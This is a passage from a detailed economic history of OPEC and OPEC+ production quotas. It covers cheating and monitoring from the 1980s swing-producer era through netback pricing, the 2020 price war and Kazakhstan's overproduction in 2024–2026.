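Iran ignored its first quota. It had been at war with Iraq since September 1980 and needed money. In a comment printed with Gately's paper, the economist James Griffin gives quarterly estimates of Iran's output: 2.3 million barrels a day in the spring of 1982 and 2.6 million at the end of the year, more than twice its quota. Time's *OPEC's failure to agree on quotas could bring it down* put Iran's output as high as 3.2 million. Saudi Arabia made room for the extra oil by cutting its own output from 8.1 million barrels a day in the first quarter to 5.4 million in the last.

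In February 1983 Norway and the British National Oil Corporation cut their prices. Nigeria's oil competed with theirs, and its output had dropped from 1.4 million to 0.8 million barrels a day within one quarter, so it said it would match the cuts. After 12 days of talks in London, OPEC lowered its benchmark price from $34 to $29 a barrel, the first such cut in its history, according to Kohl and Rendall in *OPEC and the World Oil Market*. It also set a ceiling of 17.5 million barrels a day and new quotas, doubling Iran's to 2.4 million.

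Saudi Arabia received no quota in 1983. It agreed to act as swing producer, supplying whatever the market would take at $29 a barrel after the other members had sold their shares. OPEC's production ceiling left it about 5 million barrels a day, with no guarantee that it could sell that much. This arrangement left one country to make the kind of cuts that Texas had spread across many wells.

In October 1984 Norway and Britain lowered their prices again, and Nigeria followed. OPEC reduced the ceiling to 16 million barrels a day and gave Saudi Arabia a quota of 4.353 million. In practice the Saudis went on absorbing the surplus.

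### How members overproduced

Four months after the London agreement, a senior delegate accused Nigeria, Iran and the United Arab Emirates of flouting their quotas, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *OPEC affirms spring pact but argues over violations* (1983).

A member that wanted to sell more than its quota had to find buyers for the extra oil, usually by undercutting the official price. An open cut would have broken the agreement, so sellers looked for less visible ones, such as giving a customer longer to pay or charging for a poorer grade of oil than they delivered. By September 1985 almost all the members apart from Saudi Arabia were discounting, according to *Saudi Move Toward Oil Price Cut Told*, an Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times.

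Barter hid the real price more thoroughly. Suppose a government trades a million barrels, at an official price of $28 each, for machinery invoiced at $28 million that it could have bought elsewhere for $25 million. Its accounts show the official price, but it has really sold the oil for $25 a barrel.

Members could also argue about what they had promised to limit. Kemp, a Reuters analyst, explains that the quotas covered crude oil but not condensate, a light liquid that comes up with natural gas. Refiners can use condensate much as they use light crude, so it competes with the oil under quota. The definition made a large difference for Algeria. Griffin estimates that it produced about 650,000 barrels a day in 1985, just inside its quota of 663,000. The EIA, which counts condensate, puts its output at 1,036,000, or 56 percent above the quota. OPEC's own records include a footnote on this distinction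 for Venezuela, whose 1983 quota was 1.675 million barrels a day of crude, or 1.7 million with condensate.

By 1989 OPEC's figures listed both "wellhead production" and "supply", and a member could report different amounts for the two if it put oil into storage or drew it out.

The swing arrangement made overproduction more attractive. In the five-producer example from Texas, an overproducer lost a little from the fall in price it caused, but here Saudi Arabia cut its own output to prevent that fall. If Nigeria sold an extra 200,000 barrels a day at close to $29, it gained nearly $5.8 million a day and lost nothing on its other sales. Griffin (1992), in *OPEC and World Oil Prices*, calls the policy seriously defective because it did not penalize cheating. The economist Morris Adelman, in another comment on Gately's paper, observed that small members cheat readily because they know the others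 will cover for them, while the largest member cannot let itself become "everybody's favorite patsy".

Much of the adjustment needed no decision by the Saudi government. Saudi Arabia sold nearly all its oil at the official price to the American companies that had once owned Aramco, and those companies bought less of it when other members' oil was cheaper.

Overproduction by other members explains only about half of Saudi Arabia's shortfall against its quota. In the third quarter of 1985 OPEC produced 15.1 million barrels a day. Saudi Arabia produced 2.5 million of that, 1.85 million below its quota. The other twelve members produced 12.6 million against quotas totalling about 11.65 million, an excess of about 950,000. The remaining 900,000 barrels a day of the Saudi shortfall arose because demand for OPEC oil was below the ceiling. Had every other member kept to its quota, Saudi Arabia would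 still have sold only about 3.45 million barrels a day.

### The committee and the auditors

OPEC tried to police the quotas. On December 26, 1984, its conference resolved to create a Ministerial Executive Council of five oil ministers, chaired by Ahmed Zaki Yamani of Saudi Arabia. Two days later, Seymour reported in the trade newsletter Middle East Economic Survey (MEES) that all 13 governments had approved the council (*OPEC ENDORSES WATCHDOG BODY TO MONITOR PRICE AND PRODUCTION DISCIPLINE*).

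Early in 1985 the council chose a Dutch auditing firm, Klynveld Kraayenhof, to check members' production and prices. The auditors hired Lloyds of London to follow tankers, according to MEES's *OPEC Auditors Ask Lloyds to Track Tankers*. This let them verify exports without relying on the exporters' figures.

In October the council postponed the price audit but continued to check volumes, according to MEES's *OPEC's MEC Puts Off Price Audit*. The postponement left a large gap in the checks, since members used discounts to sell their extra oil. By then Saudi Arabia was also selling below the official price, so the council's chairman presumably had little wish to push for the audit.

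The monitoring lapsed when the quotas collapsed. OPEC then sent three ministers around the member countries to ask them to stop overproducing, and in December 1987 it decided to bring the auditors back. In early 1988 the Dutch firm prepared to visit all 13 members at once and submit monthly reports, according to MEES's *Audit Firm to Visit OPEC Member Countries* (1988). By the second round, in May, the plan covered only the 12 countries that had signed the latest agreement, which left out Iraq. A year later the United Arab Emirates gave no output figures to an OPEC meeting, so MEES's *OPEC'S APRIL OUTPUT FIGURES* (1989) used its own estimates.

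Adelman thought poor information handicapped OPEC, because members often falsified their production figures and consumption data came months late. Better data might have settled disputes over small amounts. But delegates could already name the main offenders in 1983, before there were any auditors, and naming them had changed little. An auditor could report that a country was 200,000 barrels over its quota, but OPEC still had no way to penalize it.

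### Netback pricing and the flood of 1985–86

OPEC's output fell from 16.2 million barrels a day in April 1985 to 14.2 million in May. MEES's *OPEC'S SECOND-QUARTER CRUDE PRODUCTION HITS 20-YEAR LOW* (1985) reports a second-quarter average of 14.7 million, which implies about 13.7 million for June. Saudi output fell from above 10 million barrels a day in early 1981 to 2.4 million in July 1985 and, according to Griffin, 2.2 million in August.

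In a June 1985 message quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Saudis Said to Have Exceeded OPEC Quota*, King Fahd of Saudi Arabia had warned OPEC's ministers that if members felt free to act as they liked, "such freedom should be enjoyed by all". Yamani had also threatened to flood the market, but by July he seemed to be backing away, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Issue of Production Quotas Shelved*.

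In September MEES revealed that Saudi Arabia had signed contracts with Exxon, Texaco and Mobil on new terms, called netback pricing. The contracts took effect on October 1, two days before an OPEC meeting. Under a netback contract, the buyer and seller set the price of the crude only after it has been refined. They take the market value of the petrol, heating oil and other products made from it, and subtract agreed amounts for refining, transport and the refiner's profit.

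World Oil's *Boom to bust* explains that the netback system guaranteed refiners' margins and moved the risk of a price fall from the buyer to the producer. Suppose a contract allows the refiner $3 a barrel for costs and profit. If the products from one barrel sell for $29, the refiner pays $26 for the crude. If the products sell for only $19, the refiner pays $16 and still keeps its $3. Under an ordinary contract at $28, the refiner would have lost more than $9 on that second barrel.

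A refiner with a guaranteed margin wants to process as much crude as it can, so netback contracts helped Saudi Arabia recover its sales quickly. But refiners normally buy less crude when product prices fall, and these contracts gave them little reason to do so. More products therefore reached the market and pushed prices lower.

Other members adopted netbacks too. In December OPEC abandoned its output agreement, and Saudi Arabia and its neighbours set out to produce what they considered their fair share. Griffin's quarterly estimates show how output changed, in millions of barrels a day:

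| Quarter | Saudi Arabia | Other OPEC members | All OPEC |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–March 1985 | 3.6 | 12.6 | 16.2 |
| April–June 1985 | 2.7 | 12.2 | 14.9 |
| July–September 1985 | 2.5 | 12.6 | 15.1 |
| October–December 1985 | 4.1 | 13.5 | 17.6 |
| January–March 1986 | 4.3 | 13.1 | 17.4 |
| April–June 1986 | 4.7 | 13.9 | 18.6 |

The spot price, at which traders buy single cargoes, was still about $28 at the end of 1985. In the first half of 1986 it fell to $14, and by July it was about $12. Brent, the main North Sea crude, briefly sold for less than $9. OPEC was then producing more than 19.5 million barrels a day, and nearly every member was exceeding its old quota.

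The size of the price fall puzzled some economists. In the discussion of Gately's paper, Robert Pindyck pointed out that OPEC output fell by 8 million barrels a day between 1979 and 1981 while buyers built up large stocks, and the price rose from $14 to $32. It seemed implausible to him that 3 million more barrels a day from the Gulf producers could undo nearly all of that price rise. He also blamed a warm North American winter, slow economic growth and weak energy use in developing countries.

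There was also disagreement about whether the netback contracts caused the price crash. *What else did the price crash do*, an article in the trade publication Energy Detente, treats them as a consequence of it. The timing is evidence against this for Saudi Arabia, which signed its contracts while oil still sold for about $27.50. It is more plausible for the producers who copied the Saudis once the price was falling. *Oil Pricing Regimes* (Mabro, 2001) describes the contracts as part of "an undeclared price war", in which they could have been both a cause and a consequence of the crash.

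### Whether Saudi Arabia was punishing the others

Analysts disagreed from the start about whether Saudi Arabia was punishing other producers or competing with them. In game theory, a punishment hurts the punisher now and benefits it only if it changes how others behave later. A producer that raises output because it earns more that way, whatever the others do, is just competing. In the Los Angeles Times article *Saudis Drop Price of Oil, Report Says*, Raymond Urban of Duff & Phelps suggested that the Saudis might never use the netback contracts and only wanted to show OPEC's members that they were serious. Thomas McHale of Drexel Burnham Lambert thought they were tired of being the swing producer and were not bluffing.

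Adelman saw relations within OPEC as a game of chicken in which the Saudis occasionally had to carry out a threat to stay credible. They broke up an OPEC meeting in January 1983, and within two months the other members accepted quotas. He wrote that the Saudis prevailed again in 1985–86, but this time it took nine months and halved the oil price.

The revenue figures suggest a simpler motive. At $28 a barrel, the 2.2 million barrels a day of August 1985 earned Saudi Arabia about $62 million a day. At its quota of 4.35 million, it could earn as much with the price at just over $14. Production cost it less than 50 cents a barrel, so nearly all of this was profit. The other members had no such protection against a lower price. At $28 a barrel in the second quarter of 1985 and $14 a year later, Saudi revenue fell from about $76 million a day to $66 million, while Nigeria's fell from $39 million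 to $22 million.

Gately tested the choice with a simulation of the oil market. He grouped Saudi Arabia with Kuwait, the United Arab Emirates and Qatar, and compared starting prices of $26, $18 and $10. The group's revenue in 1986 was about the same at $18 as at $26, because extra sales made up for the lower price, but it was almost 20 percent lower at $10. The rest of OPEC earned less that year at each lower price. Keeping the price at $26 would have required the Saudi group to hold back output for about another ten years.

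So a moderate price cut suited the Saudis whether or not other producers changed their behavior. A price of $12 was harder to explain, and Gately thought that Saudi Arabia would have cut output at that point even if it considered only its own interests. Griffin disagreed, calling the strategy a "no-lose gambit". If the extra Saudi output restored discipline among producers, Saudi Arabia could sell more at the old price. If it failed, cheap oil would make demand grow, and the countries with the largest reserves would benefit most.

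In a later, more formal account, *The 1985-86 Oil Price Collapse and Afterwards*, Griffin and William Neilson (1994) argue that Saudi Arabia stopped being the swing producer when its profit fell below the Cournot level. This is the profit each producer earns when there is no agreement and each chooses its most profitable output given what the others produce (about $278 million a day each in the five-producer example). Below that level, a producer does worse by cooperating than it would with no cartel. The Saudis then adopted what Griffin and Neilson call a tit-for-tat strategy, raising their own output when others overproduced.

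The output figures also suggest that Saudi Arabia was giving up the swing role more than attacking other producers. According to Hartshorn in *NETBACKS AND THE PRICE COLLAPSE*, the stated aim of the netback contracts was to bring Saudi output back up to its quota. Output averaged 4.1 million barrels a day in the last quarter of 1985 and 4.3 million in the next, close to the quota of 4.35 million. Saudi Arabia had pumped 10 million barrels a day five years earlier, so it could have punished other producers much harder. The Saudis hoped that low prices would bring the others into line, but they would probably have abandoned the swing role anyway.

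### The quotas after the collapse

In early August 1986 OPEC's members, apart from Iraq, agreed to return to their 1984 quotas for two months. In December they agreed on lower quotas and a fixed price of $18 a barrel, and Saudi Arabia soon stopped selling on netback terms. Much of the December cut was nominal, because Iraq's share made up nearly half of it and Iraq refused to take part (Los Angeles Times, *OPEC Accord May Prove Too Complex to Implement*). By September 1987 most members were reportedly overproducing again.

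Saudi Arabia's behaviour in 1988 looks more like deliberate punishment. Iraq was producing at capacity, and the United Arab Emirates had also raised its output. By the end of October the Saudis were reportedly pumping 7 million barrels a day against a quota of 4.3 million, "as an object lesson to other overproducers" (Los Angeles Times, 1988). Oil was already selling for at least $4 below the $18 target. In November the members reached a new agreement, and Saudi Arabia accepted a quota of 4.5 million.

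However, Iraq returned to the quota system in the November deal only because the other members gave it the same quota as Iran, 2.64 million barrels a day. Iraq had rejected its previous quota of 1.54 million. Eleven countries took smaller shares to make room, according to the Los Angeles Times' *OPEC Stops Squabbling, Agrees on Oil Price Boost*.

Griffin explains why tit-for-tat deterred so little cheating. If a member declares its quota unfair and announces that it will produce an extra 500,000 barrels a day, and the others believe that nothing will change its mind, flooding the market only hurts them, so they tolerate the extra output. The threat would work better if all the members joined in, but when Saudi Arabia acts alone, a small producer may still gain by cheating. A later statistical study (Dibooglu) finds no significant link between ordinary overproduction by Saudi Arabia and by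 the other members. The Saudis retaliated by overproducing only when the others' overproduction was large, which allowed a good deal of smaller cheating.

### The sudden growth of reserves

During these years members also argued over how to set quotas, and one proposal was to take account of each country's oil reserves. Reserves are the oil that a producer expects to recover from known fields. Each government published its own figure, and outsiders could not check it because they had no access to the field data.

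OPEC's declared reserves grew slowly from 392 billion barrels in 1970 to 448 billion in 1984, according to the CIA's *OPEC HANDBOOK STATISTICAL ANNEX*. By January 1990 the total was 772 billion in Griffin's table, an increase of 72 percent in about five years. The two sources may have compiled their figures differently, but that could hardly account for such a large gap.

One explanation is that governments raised their reserve figures to win larger quotas. The timing fits, and there were no discoveries on that scale. Gately noted in 1986 that discoveries in the Middle East had fallen sharply since 1970. Some of the numbers also look more like claims than measurements. Iraq's reported reserves in 1990 were exactly 100.0 billion barrels. Saudi Arabia declared 257.6 billion in 1990 and 258.6 billion at the end of 2019. Even at its low 1989 rate of output, it would have pumped 56 billion barrels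 in between. New finds and better estimates could replace that much oil, but they are unlikely to have matched it so closely.

The other explanation is that the old figures were too low. Reserves normally grow as companies drill and learn more about a field. Adelman pointed out that the United States had 20 billion barrels of reserves in 1945. Over the next forty years it produced 100 billion, not counting Alaska, and still had 16 billion left. The Middle East had seen far less drilling, with 6,827 oil wells in 1990 against more than 600,000 in the United States, so its estimates had plenty of room to rise. But Adelman also noted that investment inside OPEC had shrunk radically, so new drilling is a poor explanation for a jump in the late 1980s. A reassessment of old fields is more plausible. A government could have reassessed its fields honestly and still chosen to publish the results when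 quotas were under discussion.

If countries raised their declared reserves to gain larger quotas, they mostly failed. In January 1990 the United Arab Emirates had 13 percent of the declared reserves of the ten countries in the quota table, but less than 6 percent of their combined quotas, a smaller share than in 1984. Saudi Arabia's share of the quotas had also fallen. Iraq's had nearly doubled, but only because Iraq stayed out of the quota system until the other members agreed to give it the same quota as Iran.

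### Kuwait's overproduction and the Iraqi invasion

Kuwait and the United Arab Emirates were the most persistent overproducers of the late 1980s. Converted to daily rates, the annual totals in Griffin's table show that Kuwait produced about 1.8 million barrels a day in 1989, when its quota averaged less than 1.1 million. The Emirates produced about 2 million, nearly twice their quota.

OPEC responded by raising Kuwait's quota by 31 percent from January 1990, to 1.5 million barrels a day, while raising Saudi Arabia's by 7 percent and leaving the Emirates' unchanged. Iran in 1983 and Iraq in 1988 had also gained larger quotas after disregarding their old ones. Members could see that overproduction brought in money immediately and might improve their position at the next negotiation.

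Kuwait soon exceeded its larger quota. At a meeting in May 1990, it promised to cut 400,000 barrels a day to return to 1.5 million, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *PRICES UP, BUT MARKET SKEPTICAL ON OPEC CUTS*. Saudi Arabia was 430,000 barrels a day over its own quota. The Emirates, which considered its quota unfair, agreed to cut output to 1.9 million barrels a day, according to Los Angeles Times' *Members of OPEC Agree to Keep Output Within Quotas*. This was still about 800,000 above its quota. Brent fell to $16 after the meeting.

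Iraq came out of its war with Iran deeply in debt and depended on oil for nearly all its export income. At its 1990 quota of 3.14 million barrels a day, each dollar off the price cost it about $1.1 billion a year. In July 1990 it publicly accused Kuwait and the Emirates of overproducing to drive the price down, and called this an attack on its economy. It also accused Kuwait of taking Iraqi oil from the Rumaila field, which crosses the border between the two countries. Texas had dealt with both problems, producers exceeding output limits and neighbours draining a shared reservoir, through the Railroad Commission.

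The first complaint had a basis in fact, though Iraq itself had refused to observe a quota from 1986 to 1988. Overproduction alone probably did not lead to the invasion. Iraq also wanted relief from its war debts, some of which it owed to Kuwait, and it had long-standing claims on Kuwaiti territory. OPEC's ministers met in Geneva on July 26 and 27, as Iraqi troops massed near the border. They kept Kuwait's quota at 1.5 million barrels a day and raised the Emirates' to the same level. Iraq invaded Kuwait on August 2.

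After Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, the United Nations embargoed oil from both countries, which removed about 4 million barrels a day from the market. At the end of the month, OPEC's ministers agreed that the other members would raise production as needed. Saudi Arabia had the most spare capacity, and its quota rose from 5.4 million barrels a day before the invasion to 8 million when OPEC set quotas again in April 1991.

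## OPEC+ and the monitoring of quotas since 2016

OPEC kept national quotas for twenty years after the Gulf War. In December 2011, after months of failing to agree on shares, its members adopted a single ceiling of 30 million barrels a day without dividing it into national quotas. Few members had reason to regret the decision, because oil sold for more than $100 a barrel for most of the next three years.

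### Why Russia joined

High prices also financed new competition from American companies that had learned to produce oil from shale. U.S. crude output rose from about 5 million barrels a day in 2008 to nearly 9 million in 2014. The price of Brent fell from about $115 in June 2014 to less than $30 in January 2016.

In November 2014, early in the oil price collapse, OPEC's ministers kept the production ceiling unchanged. Ali al-Naimi, the Saudi oil minister, argued that high-cost producers should give up market share to low-cost ones. Saudi Arabia was refusing the role of swing producer it had played in the early 1980s. Shale output fell by about a million barrels a day between the spring of 2015 and the autumn of 2016, but the decision cost OPEC's members much of their export revenue. The U.S. Energy Information Administration (EIA) estimates that their net revenue from oil exports fell from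 about $750 billion in 2014 to about $430 billion in 2016.

A cut by OPEC alone would have raised the price for every producer, including Russia, which was pumping about 11 million barrels a day. A larger group would keep more of the benefit of its cuts. Russia had promised to help OPEC in the winter of 2001–02 but largely ignored the promise. By 2016 it had better reasons to keep such a promise, because oil and gas had supplied about half of its federal revenue before the price fell, and Western sanctions over Ukraine had made it harder for Russia to borrow.

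The first attempt at a joint freeze, at a meeting in Doha in April 2016, failed because Saudi Arabia would not freeze its output unless Iran did the same, and Iran wanted to recover the sales it had lost under sanctions. On November 30 OPEC agreed to cut about 1.2 million barrels a day and gave its members individual quotas again. On December 10 eleven countries outside OPEC promised to cut another 558,000, including 300,000 from Russia. Under these terms, Iran could raise its output slightly, Libya and Nigeria had no limits because violence had disrupted their fields, and some of the non-OPEC countries could count the natural decline of old fields towards their cuts. The agreement between OPEC and the other countries, called the Declaration of Cooperation, is still the basis of OPEC+.

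### Who counts the barrels

A Joint Ministerial Monitoring Committee, made up of ministers from some of the OPEC and non-OPEC countries, reviews members' output. According to the price-reporting agency Argus Media, the committee can only make recommendations, and full meetings of OPEC+ decide policy.

The larger change from the 1980s is in how OPEC measures output. It now judges members by "secondary sources", a group of outside organizations that estimate each country's monthly crude output. According to MEES, OPEC averages their estimates and uses the result as an independent measure. The Dutch auditors of the 1980s had to visit a country, but the secondary sources can work from tanker movements and market contacts, so they can estimate output even when a government withholds its figures.

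OPEC+ members still choose which sources estimate their output. They dropped the International Energy Agency, which represents consuming countries, in 2022. In February 2025 they unanimously dropped the EIA and the consultancy Rystad Energy and added three data firms, Kpler, OilX and ESAI. The other five sources were Argus, Wood Mackenzie, S&P Global Platts, IHS Markit and Energy Intelligence. With eight estimates in the average, one lenient source would make little difference, but a source that wants to stay on the list may not want to always give the highest estimate.

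Members can also still argue about what counts toward a quota. In June 2025, during a short war between Israel and Iran, the International Energy Agency put Saudi output at 9.8 million barrels a day, well above the Saudi quota. The Saudi energy ministry replied that it had supplied only 9.35 million to the market, in line with its quota, and had moved the rest into storage or other locations.

### How a group rate hides overproduction

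OPEC reports compliance, which it calls conformity, as the actual cut divided by the promised cut. A country that promised to cut 100,000 barrels a day and cut 80,000 has a rate of 80 percent. The group's rate is total actual cuts divided by total promised cuts, so one country cutting more than it promised can offset another's failure to cut. A cut counts whether or not the country intended it.

Under the 2016 agreement, Iraq promised to cut 210,000 barrels a day from a baseline of 4.56 million, and Venezuela promised to cut 95,000 from 2.07 million. In May 2018, Iraq was producing about 4.45 million barrels a day, so it had made roughly half its promised cut. Venezuela's output had fallen to about 1.4 million by OPEC's secondary sources, a drop roughly seven times its promised cut, because its oil industry was collapsing for lack of money and maintenance.

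| | Promised cut (barrels a day) | Actual cut (barrels a day) | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq | 210,000 | about 110,000 | about 50% |
| Venezuela | 95,000 | about 670,000 | about 700% |
| Both together | 305,000 | about 780,000 | about 255% |

In May 2018 Iraq had made only half its cut, but Venezuela's output had fallen so far that the two countries' combined compliance was above 250 percent. The rate for all twelve OPEC members with limits was 152 percent. In June OPEC's conference resolved to bring that rate down to 100 percent, which in practice let Saudi Arabia and other countries with spare capacity replace the oil that Venezuela could no longer produce. Iran objected that nobody had the right to another member's share.

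Comparing OPEC+'s total output with the total of its quotas can hide overproduction by individual members. In November 2025 the eight members that were then adjusting their quotas every month produced 90,000 barrels a day less than their collective target, Argus Media reported. Kazakhstan produced 170,000 barrels a day more than its quota, so the other seven together must have produced 260,000 less than theirs, partly because some were making up for earlier overproduction and partly because some could not produce more.

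### The price war of March 2020

As the coronavirus spread beyond China in early March 2020, Saudi Arabia proposed that OPEC+ cut another 1.5 million barrels a day. Russia refused. Its oil companies had complained for years that every cut helped American shale producers win customers. On March 6 the Russian energy minister, Alexander Novak, said that every country could produce as it pleased from April 1, when the existing limits expired.

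Saudi Arabia responded within a day. Its state oil company, Saudi Aramco, cut its April prices by $6 to $8 a barrel and then announced that it would supply 12.3 million barrels a day, compared with the about 9.7 million it had produced daily in February. On March 9 Brent fell by 24 percent, its largest one-day drop since the Gulf War of 1991.

The 2020 price war looked more like punishment than the Saudi increase of 1985–86, which had only brought Saudi output back to its quota. A month after it began, Russia accepted a much larger cut than the one it had refused, but it might well have done so without a price war. By then, because of the pandemic, the International Energy Agency expected April demand to be 29 million barrels a day lower than a year before, and the world was running out of places to store oil. U.S. President Donald Trump was also pressing Saudi Arabia and Russia to settle,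 since American producers faced ruin.

On April 12 OPEC+ agreed to cut about 9.7 million barrels a day in May and June, then 7.7 million until the end of the year and 5.8 million until April 2022. The first figure would have been 10 million, but Mexico refused to cut more than 100,000. Most countries used their October 2018 output as the baseline and cut it by about 23 percent. Saudi Arabia and Russia each used a baseline of 11 million, which gave both a quota of about 8.5 million.

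The headline figure overstates how much the agreement cut output from its level before the price war. Saudi Arabia's cut was 2.5 million barrels a day from its baseline but only about 1.2 million from its February output. The total cut was still the largest that oil producers had ever agreed on, but it came too late to prevent a glut. On April 20 the main American crude contract closed at minus $37.63 a barrel, because traders who held it would have had to take delivery of oil they could not store.

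### Texas considers prorationing again

Two Texas shale producers, Pioneer Natural Resources and Parsley Energy, asked the Railroad Commission that spring to determine reasonable market demand, the first step towards reviving the output limits that OPEC's founders had taken as a model sixty years earlier. One of the three commissioners, Ryan Sitton, was interested. He had discussed the idea by telephone in March with OPEC's secretary general, Mohammed Barkindo, who invited him to an OPEC meeting.

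The Commission heard more than 50 witnesses on April 14 in a meeting of nearly 11 hours, according to World Oil's *Oil regulator officially closes the door on production cuts in Texas*. Scott Sheffield, Pioneer's president, told the commissioners that without long-term regulation "we will disappear as an industry". The Texas Tribune's *Texas agency won't cut oil production despite cratering prices* (2020) also quotes him telling those who preferred to leave things to the market that he had never seen a free market in 35 years as a chief executive. Foreign governments were already deciding how much oil to sell, so in his view Texas could only choose whether to take part.

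Sitton's draft order would have cut the state's output by 20 percent, or about a million barrels a day, until world demand rose above 85 million barrels a day. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, it would have exempted operators producing less than 1,000 barrels a day, much as marginal wells had been exempt since 1931, and would have taken effect only if other states and countries cut 4 million barrels a day.

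That condition dealt with the most serious practical objection, that other producers would replace any oil Texas held back. Federal import controls and limits in neighbouring states had once guarded against this, but they were gone by 2020.

Commissioner Christi Craddick also wanted advice on whether an order could legally apply to the whole state or had to go field by field, and whether it could exempt marginal wells and small operators, according to McGinnis Lochridge's *Railroad Commission of Texas Decision on Prorating Oil Production*. On April 21 the Commission postponed its decision for two weeks. The chairman, Wayne Christian, wanted to "make darn sure" that it had the state attorney general's opinion, S&P Global (2020) reported. For 90 days from April 17, Oklahoma's regulator allowed producers to reduce output or shut wells to prevent economic waste, but did not require it, according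 to JD Supra (2020). Such permission helps operators whose contracts or leases oblige them to keep pumping.

Christian settled the matter before the vote with an April 29 article in the Houston Chronicle that rejected prorationing as "government central-planning in the oil patch". On May 5 he and Craddick voted to dismiss the request, and Sitton voted against. Oil & Gas Journal's *Texas regulators steer clear of mandating oil production cuts* attributes Sitton's vote to regret that the Commission had not at least tried to determine market demand and waste, even if no order followed.

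American crude output fell by about 2 million barrels a day in May, the largest monthly drop on record, without any order to cut, which supported part of the opponents' case. But it fell because the price no longer covered the cost of running many wells, and a number of producers went bankrupt that year, an outcome Sheffield had wanted the limit to prevent.

### Kazakhstan's promise to produce less

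Iraq and Nigeria were among the countries that exceeded their quotas under the April 2020 agreement. In June OPEC+ extended the full cut for another month and required these countries to compensate for their overproduction in May and June by producing below their quotas from July to September. OPEC+ repeatedly extended the deadline for this first compensation scheme and introduced a similar one in 2024.

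Kazakhstan was one of three countries that submitted compensation schedules in July 2024. It had overproduced by 620,000 barrels a day in the first half of the year and promised to make this up by September 2025, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPEC Receives Compensation Plans from Iraq, Russia and Kazakhstan* (2024). OPEC calculates this figure by adding together each month's average daily excess, so it represents about 103,000 barrels a day over six months, or about 19 million barrels in total.

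The first instalment was due that month and was only 18,000 barrels a day. Kazakhstan's quota was 1.468 million, so it should have produced 1.45 million. It produced 1.545 million, 95,000 above the promised level, according to Interfax's *OPEC Secretariat receives updated compensation plans from Iraq and Kazakhstan* (2024). (By OPEC's average its output had at least fallen since June. A survey by S&P Global (2024), one of the secondary sources, showed it rising.)

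The debt kept growing. The table shows how much Kazakhstan still had to make up under four of its schedules.

| Schedule | Still to make up (thousand barrels a day, months added together) | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | 620 | September 2025 |
| September 2025 | 2,630 | June 2026 |
| October 2025 | 2,917 | June 2026 |
| January 2026 | 3,540 | June 2026 |

The schedule of September 2025 left nearly all the compensation cuts to the final months. Interfax's *OPEC+ 'volunteers' must compensate 4.8 mln bpd of overproduction by July 2026* (2025) lists monthly cuts for Kazakhstan of 10,000 to 35,000 barrels a day until December, then 100,000 in January, 300,000 in February and so on up to 650,000 in June. Kazakhstan's quota for June 2026 turned out to be 1.6 million, so the cut would have left it 950,000, 45 percent less than it produced in November 2025. A schedule like this is easy to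 sign because the first cuts are small, but Kazakhstan was never likely to make the last ones.

In September 2025, Kazakhstan produced 306,000 barrels a day more than its quota allowed after compensation, according to TASS's *Eight OPEC+ countries increase oil output by 571,000 bpd in September*. Reuters' *Kazakhstan's October oil output down 10% from September, source says* (2025) reports that output fell 10 percent in October, to 1.69 million barrels a day, mostly because of maintenance at the country's largest field, but still exceeded the quota of 1.556 million. Output rose to 1.73 million in November.

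The October schedule, which Anil (2025) sets out month by month, would have left 2.79 million to make up from December on. The actual figure was 3.54 million, according to Report's *Four OPEC+ countries to offset excess oil output by June* (2026), about 750,000 more than planned after three months. By February the schedule required cuts of 503,000 to 669,000 barrels a day each month from January to June (TASS's *OPEC+ states to compensate for 659,000-807,000 bpd of excess oil production* (2026)). In June OPEC+ moved the deadline to the end of the year. Kazakhstan was still exceeding its quota by a wide margin, according to Interfax's *OPEC+ oil production quota to increase by 188,000 bpd in July* (2026).

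Kazakhstan had a strong motive to exceed its quota. An expansion of the Tengiz field, which BNN Bloomberg (2024) puts at $48.5 billion, was about to add 260,000 barrels a day to its capacity, and neither the government nor the investors wanted to leave the new capacity idle. The government also had limited control over production. Chevron owns half of the company that runs Tengiz and Exxon Mobil a quarter, while the Kazakh state company has 20 percent, according to Zawya. In early 2025 the energy ministry asked the operators of Tengiz and a second field, Kashagan, for sharp cuts, aiming to lower output by 297,000 barrels a day in March, Argus Media reported. OPEC's governments had also had difficulty controlling companies' output in 1965. However, a Kazakh minister may also find it convenient to blame Chevron for excess production.

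Iraq did better, after a poor start. In July 2024 it promised to produce 70,000 barrels a day below its quota, but it raised its output instead and produced 321,000 more than it had promised. By January 2026 it had only 771,000 left to make up, compared with 851,000 under its October schedule. Saudi Arabia had repaid everything by September 2025. Argus Media's *Opec+ overproducers update compensation plans* (2025) calculates that the six countries with schedules had together overproduced by an average of 252,000 barrels a day since the start of 2024, down from 305,000 in the schedules of the previous April. Rising quotas had made compliance easier by then, so the schedules do not account for all of the improvement.

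Compensation could deter overproduction if countries made the cuts they owed. In the earlier example of five producers, one that pumps 12 million barrels a day instead of 10 million gains $76 million. Suppose it must then produce 8 million for a day while the others stay at 10 million. The price rises to $62 and its profit is 8 million times $52, or $416 million, which is $84 million less than usual. It ends up $8 million worse off than if it had kept to its quota. But if it thinks there is less than about a 90 percent chance that it will have to make the cut, it can expect to gain by overproducing. Judging by Kazakhstan's experience, the chance is probably much lower. OPEC+ does not increase the cuts a country owes when it delays them, and the only penalty for missing one is a new schedule.

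### Raising the quotas in 2025

By early 2025, OPEC+'s announced cuts totalled 5.85 million barrels a day, about 5.7 percent of world supply, according to RTÉ. Most members had agreed in October 2022 to lower their quotas by a total of 2 million barrels a day. About eight of them then announced additional "voluntary" cuts of 1.65 million in April 2023 and 2.2 million in November 2023. The 2022 agreement reduced output by less than the announced amount because several countries were already producing less than their new quotas allowed. The Saudi energy minister, Prince Abdulaziz bin Salman, expected the actual reduction to be about half that amount.

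Eight countries began to reverse their most recent cut, of 2.2 million barrels a day, in April 2025, at first by 138,000 barrels a day each month. The compensation cuts due in the same months ranged from 189,000 to 435,000 barrels a day, so output would have fallen if everyone had kept their promises. The countries soon sped up the increases and by September had restored the full 2.2 million, about a year earlier than planned. In October they began to reverse the earlier cut of 1.65 million.

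OPEC+ said the market was healthy enough to absorb the extra oil. RTÉ, drawing on Reuters, reported that Kazakhstan's overproduction had angered other members, and some observers saw the increases as a punishment like Saudi Arabia's flooding of the market in 1988. The increases let Saudi Arabia sell more without exceeding its quota, but if they were a punishment, they were an unusual one, because Kazakhstan's quota also rose, from 1.468 million barrels a day to 1.556 million by October 2025. Part of its overproduction became permitted output, as had happened with Iran in 1983 and Kuwait in 1990.

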